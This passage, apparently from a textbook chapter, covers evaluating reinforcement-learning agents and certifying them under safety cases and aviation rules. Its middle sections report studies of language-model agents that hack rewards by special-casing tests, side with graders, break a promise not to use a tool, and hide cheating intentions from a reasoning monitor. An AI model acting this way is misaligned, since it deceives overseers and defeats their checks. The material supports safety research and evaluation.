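Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, but seekers then learned to surf. A surfing seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box and moves it across the floor while standing on it. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. The agents also exploited other flaws, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes.

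The reward was a poor guide to these discoveries. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to stop the surfers, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. An Elo rating can show that a team has improved, but not whether it found a new strategy or got better at an old one. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These figures clearly showed fort building, but surfing increased box movement only slightly, and an analyst who had not watched the games could easily have dismissed the change.

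The strategies also depended on the training conditions. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the starting positions, only two of the six stages appeared. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Baker and colleagues proposed measuring what agents had learned from playing hide-and-seek by retraining them on five new tasks in the same simulator. They compared these agents with untrained ones and with agents that had earned rewards for exploring.

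| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

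Agents with much practice at building forts had no advantage in building a shelter. When the researchers retrained agents from each of the six stages, those from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two construction tasks as those from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned skills in a form that is hard to reuse. Transfer tests can show that an ability carries over to other tasks, but an agent that does poorly on them may still have learned something new.

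### Telling an advance from an exploit

Surfing on a box and sacrificing a queen both surprised experts, but only the sacrifice could be of use outside the program that produced it. Three questions help to separate an advance from an exploit:

1. Does the strategy still work after engineers correct any flaw in the simulator that it relies on?
2. Does it serve the purpose for which the designer set the task?
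3. Can other people reproduce it, preferably with different software or by hand?

Box surfing fails on the first question. If agents could push themselves along only while touching the ground, a seeker on top of a box could not move it. The result on the second question is mixed. Surfing helps the seekers win, but Baker and colleagues wanted agents to learn skills that make sense in the physical world, and list surfing among the unwanted behaviours. Surfing does well on the third question, at least within the simulator. Agents reached all six stages in three of the seven versions of the environment compared. Reproducing a strategy in the same simulator rules out luck but not an exploit, which can be perfectly repeatable.

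AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre does better. The program trained under the exact rules of chess, so there is no simulated physics to correct, though an independent chess program should check its evaluation that White stands better. The manoeuvre serves the purpose of the game, which is to win. It is probably an advance, but the evidence on the third question, whether people can learn it, is thin. One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, which might be luck. A larger study with a control group could settle the question.

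The second question is necessary because some exploits involve no flaw in the program. The targets in the boat race reappeared as the game's makers intended, and no correction to the physics would stop the agent from circling. The strategy fails only because the researchers wanted the boat to finish the race.

The first question is harder to answer when nobody knows what the flaw is. Engineers can then run the policy in a second simulator with different physics, or on a real machine. For example, a simulated hospital robot might learn to squeeze between a bed and a wall because the simulator ignores light contact. Its collision count would stay at zero, but the deliveries in which it used the gap could not support a safety claim.

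A new strategy that is a real improvement can also make earlier test results less relevant. For example, a shortcut through the wards may be safe and useful, but it would take the hospital robot close to patients getting out of bed, and tests in corridors and lobbies would not have included such patients.

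## Behaviour of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model becomes an agent when its output can trigger actions. To fix a bug in a program, for example, the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. Its actions are text, including calls to tools such as a file editor. The reward usually comes at the end of the task, from a set of tests or a grader, which may be another model. The trajectory is a transcript of everything the agent read, wrote and ran, often including reasoning it wrote before acting.

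People can read such a transcript far more easily than a list of wheel speeds, but it is harder to measure. The hospital robot chooses among a few actions, so a tester can look up the probability that it accelerates. A language model builds each action from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $h$ is the transcript so far and the action $a$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_k$, then

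$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi(w_i \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) .$$

To find the probability that the agent edits a test file, a tester would have to add up this product over every command that edits one, and there are far too many. Testers instead run the agent several times on each task and count the transcripts in which it edits a test file. They need a rule or another model to identify those transcripts.

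### Reward hacking in a coding task

Suppose a developer asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests check 1900, 2000 and 2024. An agent can write the general rule, or write code that returns the expected answers for those three years and "no" for every other year. Both versions pass the tests and earn full reward, but the second is wrong about 2028. Writing the second version is reward hacking, and the case is also an instance of the identification problem that Cherep and colleagues describe. Testing other years or reading the code would expose the hack.

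*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. A model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it noticed that it could store the three answers, concluded that a grader would catch this, and wrote the correct rule instead. The circling boat in CoastRunners was reward hacking without reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. Inspecting the code can reveal a hack, but it can't show why a model wrote correct code.

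### The same tasks before and after training

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training agents. The researchers took a small model that had learned from a stronger model's transcripts and trained it further by reinforcement learning on short Python problems, rewarding an attempt only if it passed the tests. Before and after this reinforcement learning, they ran the agent three times on each of the same 100 tasks, which involved repairing faults in real software projects, and so collected 300 transcripts for each version.

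| Average per transcript | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Tool error rate | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Phrases in which the agent corrects itself | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tokens of separately marked reasoning | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Share of tool calls that declare the task complete | 1.9% | 3.0% |

The trained agent took more turns and made more tool calls than the earlier version. It solved 18 tasks that the earlier version had failed and failed one that the earlier version had solved. The extra turns and tool calls were a more substantial change than the increase in marked reasoning, which more than doubled but grew by only 35 tokens, a sentence or two in transcripts where the agent wrote thousands.

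Raoof and colleagues give three reasons for thinking this was not reward hacking. First, the agent made more faulty tool calls, whereas an agent that had learned to exploit the software reading its commands should make fewer. Second, the error rate rose only slightly, so most of the additional errors came from making more calls. Third, the share of calls declaring the task complete rose, which they consider inconsistent with an agent that had learned to stop early for an easy reward.

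The third argument is weak, because an agent that stopped early would also make fewer other calls, which would raise the same share. The longer transcripts are better evidence against early stopping. None of the three arguments addresses hacks like the leap-year one. The success on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence against those, since a trick that passes the tests for short Python problems is unlikely to repair unrelated projects. Someone would have to read the repairs to rule out special-casing altogether.

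After training, the average reward over all attempts rose from 0.19 to 0.33, but the average over attempts that finished without an error or a timeout fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Dividing the first average by the second suggests that the share of attempts that finished rose from about 29% to 61%. The additional finished attempts were probably on harder tasks, which lowered the average among finished attempts even though the agent had improved.

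Reinforcement learning does not always increase exploration. When Raoof and colleagues trained the same starting model on freelance-style tasks graded by a language model, it made 8% fewer tool calls and wrote 42% less marked reasoning. The two comparisons apparently used different test tasks, though. The starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per transcript in the first comparison and 19.7 times in the second, so the tasks strongly affect these counts.

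Exploration also stopped helping late in the run on Python problems. The agent wrote much more reasoning but made fewer useful tool calls, and about 80% of its attempts timed out. The average training reward fell from a peak of about 0.51 to about 0.13. The researchers used a version of the agent saved before the reward fell.

### Similar scores from different searches

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that try to improve machine-learning programs. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 steps per run, for a total of 324 runs. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and differed in how they chose what to try next, so the study shows how to measure an agent's search but not how training affects that search.

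The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch almost tied for first place, with average improvements of 0.193 and 0.192 as a fraction of each task's scale. The AI Scientist v2 keeps a tree of alternative programs and returns to the promising ones, while Autoresearch keeps one program and accepts a change only if the result improves. Autoresearch first beat the starting program after about 9 steps on average, and The AI Scientist v2 after about 16. The AI Scientist v2 made 30% of its gains in the second half of the run, compared with 19% for Autoresearch.

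Zou and colleagues defined 12 measures of this kind. For some of them, they used a neural network to convert each version of the program into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar structure lie close together. Reach is the greatest distance from the starting program. The effective dimension measures how many directions the search spreads over,

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^2} ,$$

where $v_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$th principal direction. It equals 1 if all changes lie along one line and 4 if they spread evenly over four directions. The table gives the rank correlation of six measures with the final improvement.

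| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best improvement so far, averaged over the run | 0.784 |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.291 |
| Effective dimension | −0.140 |
| Reach | 0.115 |
| Distinct kinds of program per step | 0.012 |
| Tokens used | −0.005 |

Agents that improved early, moved far from the starting program and kept to a few directions tended to have improved more by the end of a run. The first four correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the largest arises partly because the average improvement during a run overlaps with the improvement at its end. Reach and effective dimension would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing 12 measures, which lowers the threshold to about 0.4%. The analysis also pools all 18 tasks, so an easy task could produce both an early improvement and a large final one without either causing the other.

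The number of distinct kinds of program an agent tried had almost no relation to its score. OpenEvolve, an agent that maintains a varied population of programs, tried the most kinds and came fourth. Someone looking for new strategies therefore can't assume that the agent with the best score has tried the widest range of ideas.

Zou and colleagues suspected that Autoresearch's approach works well as long as small changes often help, but stalls when they rarely do. They built an agent that starts the same way and branches out once progress stops. It scored 0.208, the best result. They tested it on the 18 tasks that had led them to the idea, so new tasks would provide a stronger test.

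### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Transcripts alone often can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model that wants to satisfy its users and one that wants to satisfy its grader act alike whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created disagreements between them:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite.
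2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and recorded how often each used double quotation marks.

If $R_1$ is that rate when the grader supposedly wants double quotation marks and $R_2$ the rate when users do, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2} .$$

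A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents must describe these preferences as conflicting, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's training, which had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. A tester who didn't already know which party the model was trained to please could not tell whether the result had this cause or came from an error in the method.

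They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the measure changed little across versions, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that later versions just learn better from documents.

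In another experiment, which tested honesty, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completion and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
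|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded completion didn't create the dishonesty. The opposite belief almost removed it. If this version kept its promises in a test, evaluators could therefore infer little about what it would do under a different grader.

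Models that had learned reward hacking also shifted more towards the grader's preferred style. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in a version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, also an open model, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to hack.

All these results come from copies that the researchers trained further, so they describe closely related policies, not the frozen policy itself. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One negative result from a training-course project on a different model doesn't overturn the findings on o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

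### Why traits spread during training

A habit can become more common in training even if it doesn't itself earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it does not. Suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a weight $w$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In this simple case, the share of attempts with the trait changes by

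$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sw]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]} .$$

The trait spreads if it is positively correlated with whatever training favours.

Suppose an agent reads the tests before editing in 40% of its attempts, and 60% of those attempts pass, compared with 50% of the others. If training gives passing attempts a weight of 1.5 and failing ones a weight of 1, the covariance is 0.012 and the average weight is 1.27. The share of attempts that begin with reading the tests rises from 40% to 40.9%. If training only reweighted attempts in this way, further rounds would raise the share to at most $0.24/0.54$, or 44%, which is the share among passing attempts. In a real network, however, all tasks share the same parameters, so reinforcing the habit on one task can strengthen it on others.

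*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests the equation on a simple policy that stores a probability for each action. In that test, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates and quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could use these measurements to find which part of training encourages an unwanted trait, and change that part instead of penalising the trait wherever it appears.

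This approach may also explain why reward-seeking could spread. A trick that works only on leap-year tests is reinforced only by training on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. *Physics of RL*, which uses an earlier mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. This is a hypothesis about real models, and it conflicts with the common advice to vary training tasks so that an agent can't rely on narrow tricks.

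### Using models to read transcripts

Large training runs produce too many transcripts for people to read, so researchers often use language models to read them. Raoof and colleagues gave GPT-5 30 pairs of transcripts, each pair showing the same task before and after training. GPT-5 preferred the later transcript in 25 pairs (83%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 94%). The second training run shortened the agent's work, and GPT-5 still preferred the later transcript in 22 of 30 pairs, so it wasn't simply favouring longer transcripts. However, one of its published verdicts refers to "the baseline" and "the post-RL trace", so it may have had information about which transcript came from the trained agent. Hiding that information and swapping the order of each pair would make the comparison fairer.

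A reader can also sort transcripts into types. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) studied agents called auditors, which question other models to find hidden behaviours. To see how the auditors' strategies changed during training, Rosu and Wang had a small model summarise each of 81,000 transcripts in a paragraph. They then converted the summaries into lists of numbers, clustered them and named each cluster by contrasting it with others, which produced 14 types of strategy. This method resembles the trajectory clustering used on StarCraft agents, but it doesn't require defining 51 features first. However, if a summary leaves out an important detail, the later steps can't recover it.

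A reader makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the estimated frequency of a behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of transcripts, and the reader flags a share $r$ of those and a share $e$ of the rest, then the share of all transcripts it flags is

$$f = pr + (1-p)e , \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f - e}{r - e} .$$

Suppose a reader flags 3% of transcripts, catches 80% of the reward hacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. The true rate of hacking is then about 2.5%. If the reader wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts instead, the true rate is about 1.3%. A small error in the false-positive rate $e$ can therefore halve the estimate when the behaviour is rare.

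Published error rates apply only to the readers and tasks they were measured on. Rosu and Wang's best auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. If this means that it wrongly accuses 0.4% of harmless targets, a reader with the same error rate would raise about 320 false alarms in 81,000 transcripts, while a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts would appear in only about eight of them. The auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, but this score is not the share of hidden behaviours it found. The researchers planted those behaviours themselves, and behaviours that arise in training may be harder to recognise.

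Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, because someone has to read transcripts that the reader did not flag. If people check a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts and find no hacks, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share that contain hacks. With 81,000 unflagged transcripts, about 800 could still contain missed hacks.

A reader who sees only an agent's written reasoning will miss some actions aimed at the grader. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 18% of the transcripts with such an action therefore contained no reasoning about the grader, and the share is higher if some transcripts contain the reasoning without the action.

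### When a measure becomes a training signal

A developer who can detect an unwanted behaviour may be tempted to penalise it in training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tried this on a model that passed the tests in coding tasks without solving the problem. A second model read the first model's written reasoning, and the researchers lowered the reward when it revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to hide its intention but still cheated often.

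A count of openly discussed shortcuts depends on two things. If the model takes a shortcut in a share $p$ of tasks and mentions it in a share $q$ of those cases, the count measures

$$m = pq .$$

A penalty on $m$ can reduce either how often a model takes shortcuts or how often it mentions them. Suppose it takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks and mentions 90% of them, so that $m$ is 9%. Training could lower $m$ to 4.5% by halving either rate, but only taking fewer shortcuts is an improvement.

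In the second case, a reader that relied on the written reasoning could catch at most 90% of the shortcuts before the penalty and 45% afterwards, so an error rate measured before training would be badly out of date. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

The same thing happened when Rosu and Wang trained their auditors. They first rewarded an auditor according to how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. When they rewarded it for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing pairs of investigations worked better. They also had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms rare.

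The reward can also stop tracking the quality of the result even when no one has added a penalty. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers can detect this only with a measure that is not used in training.

To detect shortcuts, such a measure could run the agent's final code against tests the agent has never seen, and people could check a sample of transcripts after each round of training. Even a separate measure can become less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of an agent. A developer who trains fifty versions and keeps the one with the fewest detected shortcuts is also selecting for shortcuts that the measure misses, although less strongly than if training penalised detected shortcuts.

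## Safety cases and aviation certification

To approve an agent, a regulator needs both test results and a safety case. In the safety case, the developer explains in writing which claim each result supports and what else must be true for that claim to hold.

### The parts of a safety case

For the hospital delivery robot, the parts might look like this:

- The claim is what the developer wants the regulator to accept. Here it is that, with 95% confidence, the frozen policy hits a person in at most one delivery in 10,000.
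- The argument splits the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it. For example, the policy stays within the limit in simulation, the simulator does not make deliveries look safer than they are, and the hospital's robot runs the same software that the developer tested.
- The evidence supports the smaller claims. It could include 30,000 simulated deliveries without a collision, a comparison of simulated and real drives, and a record of the installed version.
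- The assumptions are conditions that the argument takes for granted, such as that no more than 20% of deliveries will cross the lobby.

Gaps in the safety argument reduce the number of collisions that can be allowed elsewhere. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 deliveries, and one delivery in 20,000 falls outside the operating domain, perhaps because of an evacuation. If the developer cautiously counts every such delivery as a collision, the other deliveries may add only one collision in 20,000, and the developer needs 60,000 collision-free simulated deliveries instead of 30,000. The chances of error in the tests also add up. If the tests of the policy and of the simulator each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does can reach 10%.

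### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues developed AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety case while engineers develop the agent. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for models that learn from labelled examples. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and its evidence, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its operating domain and set the safety requirements.
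2. **Requirements for the agent.** They translate these into requirements that the training team can use. The simulated goods vehicle's policy controls all of its movement, so its three requirements stayed the same.
3. **Data management.** A conventional project would assemble a dataset at this stage. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, so the engineers write a training plan instead and check that the simulator matches the operating domain. The developers write one test plan. A separate verification team writes another and keeps it from the developers, so that they can't tune the agent to pass it.
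4. **Learning.** The developers choose the reward and the algorithm, train one or more agents and run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The verification team runs its tests on the best agent.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the agent inside the complete system and log the sequences of states that lead to failures.

The goods vehicle got as far as the fifth stage. Its developers ran 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects. The verification team ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM.

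| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

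Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle generally met its requirements but failed the first two when it started near the obstacle. They recommended returning to the third stage.

### What remains unsupported

The collision requirement has the best support. The 500 random verification trials had 27 collisions, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.4% on the collision rate. For starts near the obstacle, the bound is about 11%, so the tests don't show that the vehicle stays within the limit there.

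The trials do not establish that the arrival rate meets the 60% requirement. After 5,000 trials, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 59% to 62%. If it is 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 trials to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is at least 60%. The model checker adds little evidence, because a chain built from complete trials largely reproduces their counts. The result near the obstacle is also inconclusive, since 57.6% of 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of 60%. The requirement doesn't specify whether the 60% applies to difficult starts or to all missions together.

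Many missions could have exceeded the limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones even where the average was below it. An average of 15.51, for example, is possible if almost three-quarters of missions spend 21 timesteps in the zones and the rest spend none. The team could settle this by counting the missions that exceeded the limit. The trials also ended when the energy ran out, so a vehicle stranded in an unsafe zone stopped adding to its recorded time there, although its cargo would still have been at risk.

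Such strandings may be common. In the random verification trials, 60.8% of missions arrived, 5.4% ended in a collision, and the remaining third or so ran out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' tests had an average of 161 of their 250 units of energy left, so they took about 89 timesteps. In the missions that ran out of energy, the vehicle may have been circling or stuck against something, since slowness alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Watching the recordings would be the quickest way to find out.

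The published formulas contain two slips that would matter in a real safety case. The number 2 stands for a collision and 3 for arrival, but the properties for the model checker require outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%, so as written they would approve a vehicle that usually crashes. The reward formula subtracts a collision penalty of −10, which would add 10 to the agent's reward for each crash. The results suggest that the software had both right. A regulator should still ask for the exact code and properties that the team ran, because a model checker checks the property it is given, even if that property is wrong.

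Imrie and colleagues treat their simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle and its surroundings, which is reasonable because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, and would then need evidence that the simulator is accurate.

### Learning assurance

Aviation regulators normally ask developers of critical software to show that their tests exercised all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this check is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the units to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage.

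EASA's approach is learning assurance, in which developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and can handle new or disturbed inputs. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, sets out objectives for this. EASA wrote that issue with supervised learning in mind, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so the objectives need some adapting for an agent that learns by trial and error.

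**Generalisation.** Applicants must give a numerical bound on how well the model will perform on new inputs. For a frozen policy, the natural unit is the episode, because the steps within an episode depend on one another. If the policy fails in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent test episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

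After 30,000 clean deliveries, this bound is 0.7% at 95% confidence, seventy times the 0.01% from the $3/n$ rule. Both are valid, but only the second would satisfy the hospital, so a regulator has to specify how tight the bound must be.

**Stability.** The model should tolerate noise and small changes in its inputs. A policy that chooses between discrete actions can't do this everywhere. If the hospital robot starts to brake when a person is two metres away, a millimetre of sensor error at that distance can change its action. A better test is whether both actions are safe near the point where the policy switches.

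**Coverage of the operating domain.** Applicants must describe the conditions in which the system will work and show that their data represent those conditions without critical gaps. A reinforcement learning agent's actions partly determine what data it gets. If a robot learns early in training to avoid a building's lobby, it will have little experience there, even though the simulator includes the lobby. Developers therefore need to record which situations the agent visited as well as which ones the simulator could produce.

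Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service, and no learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. These levels apply where a failure would do the most harm.

### The position in late 2026

In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, was planned for 2026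 but had not yet appeared.

Reinforcement learning first appears in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The issue also adds "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be somewhere else or not involved at all. EASA's announcement gives no requirements for rewards, training environments or verification. In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still described the issue as proposed. A concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules have to come from the formal proposals.

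mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes two ideas that matter for learned policies. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and wants developers to state the conditions of use and limit the remaining uncertainty. It would also let a system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. Such a benefit could be hard to prove. In Kalra and Paddock's calculations for self-driving cars, showing a 20% improvement on human drivers took 40 times as many miles as showing a death rate no worse than theirs.

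Industry is writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

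The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has objected that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. It wants evidence such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The objection is especially strong for reinforcement learning, because repeated training runs can produce very different policies. Development records are still useful because they can reveal a fault too rare for tests to find.

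The FAA currently works case by case. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and its advice is optional for the pilot. It replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably compare the two sets of answers. This role is much more limited than that of a learned policy that flies an aircraft. Learned agents have flown the X-62A, but as an experiment with a safety pilot on board.

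### The TU Delft guidelines

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, proposed guidelines specifically for reinforcement learning. The guidelines define four levels, based on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the agent has. The levels run from D, for minor consequences, to A, for catastrophic ones. An applicant must meet the requirements of its own level and every lower one.

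| Subject | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network policy | Examples of good decisions in expected cases | Use only in combinations of state and action that the applicant has tested |
| Training environment | Declaration that it fairly represents real use | A safe real environment or a highly accurate simulator, with all disturbances tested |
| Machine under control | Declaration that the training version is a fair copy | Training on real data from the machine, and safeguards in case it performs unexpectedly |
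| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | No forbidden actions or temporary "bad" states, plus safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | Declaration of robustness | Tests of worst cases, and safeguards that predict hazards and detect untested situations |
| Updates | Declaration that existing functions still work | New certification after any change |

The guidelines cover subjects that rules for supervised learning omit, such as whether a worn machine still responds as it did in training. However, they rarely specify how much evidence is enough. Terms such as "a fair number of cases" leave room for argument, whereas AMLAS-RL requires engineers to derive a numerical limit from each hazard. The Delft levels could determine which subjects an applicant must cover, and a hazard analysis could supply the numerical limits.

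Two of the strictest requirements would be hard to apply. A robot with continuous distance readings almost never receives the same input twice, so a policy restricted to tested states could hardly ever act. The rule needs to define how close a state must be to a tested one. The ban on temporary bad states would also exclude some good strategies. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice looks bad for several moves, and a delivery robot might sensibly reverse away from its goal to let a bed pass. Ribeiro and colleagues present the guidelines as a first framework and plan to try them on applications that are nearly ready for use.

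### Matching evidence to claims

AMLAS-RL and the Delft guidelines both distinguish between kinds of evidence. The table lists what each kind can support in a safety case and what a developer has to add.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What else the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | The policy has a certain habit, to a certain degree, in the chosen situations | That the habit leads to harm |
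| Groups of trajectories | The policy acts in at least these recognisable ways | How often each occurs, and that the groups are real |
| Random tests | The failure probability is below a limit | That the test conditions match real use |
| Importance sampling | The failure probability has a certain value | That the sampling did not neglect any important kind of failure |
| Automated search | The policy can fail in these configurations | How often these configurations occur |
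| Trained opponent | The worst-case failure probability is at least this high | That such an opponent is plausible |
| Proof about the network | The policy obeys a rule for every input in a region | That the rule matters, and that real inputs fall in the region |
| Model checking | The failure probability has a certain value in the model | That the model's states and probabilities are right |
| Physical trial | The system worked, or failed, under the trial conditions | That service conditions are similar, and what supervisors prevented |
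| Operating records | The failure rate so far, for a given version | The number of uneventful episodes, and the cause of each failure |
| Case reports | A certain kind of surprise can happen | That it applies to this agent |
| Transcripts | A language-model agent does something at a certain rate | The reader's rates of false alarms and missed cases |
| Development records | The team followed its process | How the finished policy behaves |

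A good argument uses one kind of evidence to fill gaps in another. For the hospital robot, an automated search might reveal collisions at a blind corner. The engineers would add that hazard to their list, prove that a braking rule prevents these collisions if the scanner's error stays within five centimetres, and measure the scanner's error in the real corridor. They would then test the whole robot on random deliveries to see whether it meets the limit.

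### Certifying the policy or the safeguard

That braking rule raises the question of whether a developer should ask the regulator to trust the learned policy or a simpler safeguard around it. Safety engineers can reasonably disagree about this. Littlewood and Strigini's advice to avoid relying on critical software supports using a safeguard. Imrie and colleagues also suggest adding a shield if the vehicle's log shows dangerous actions.

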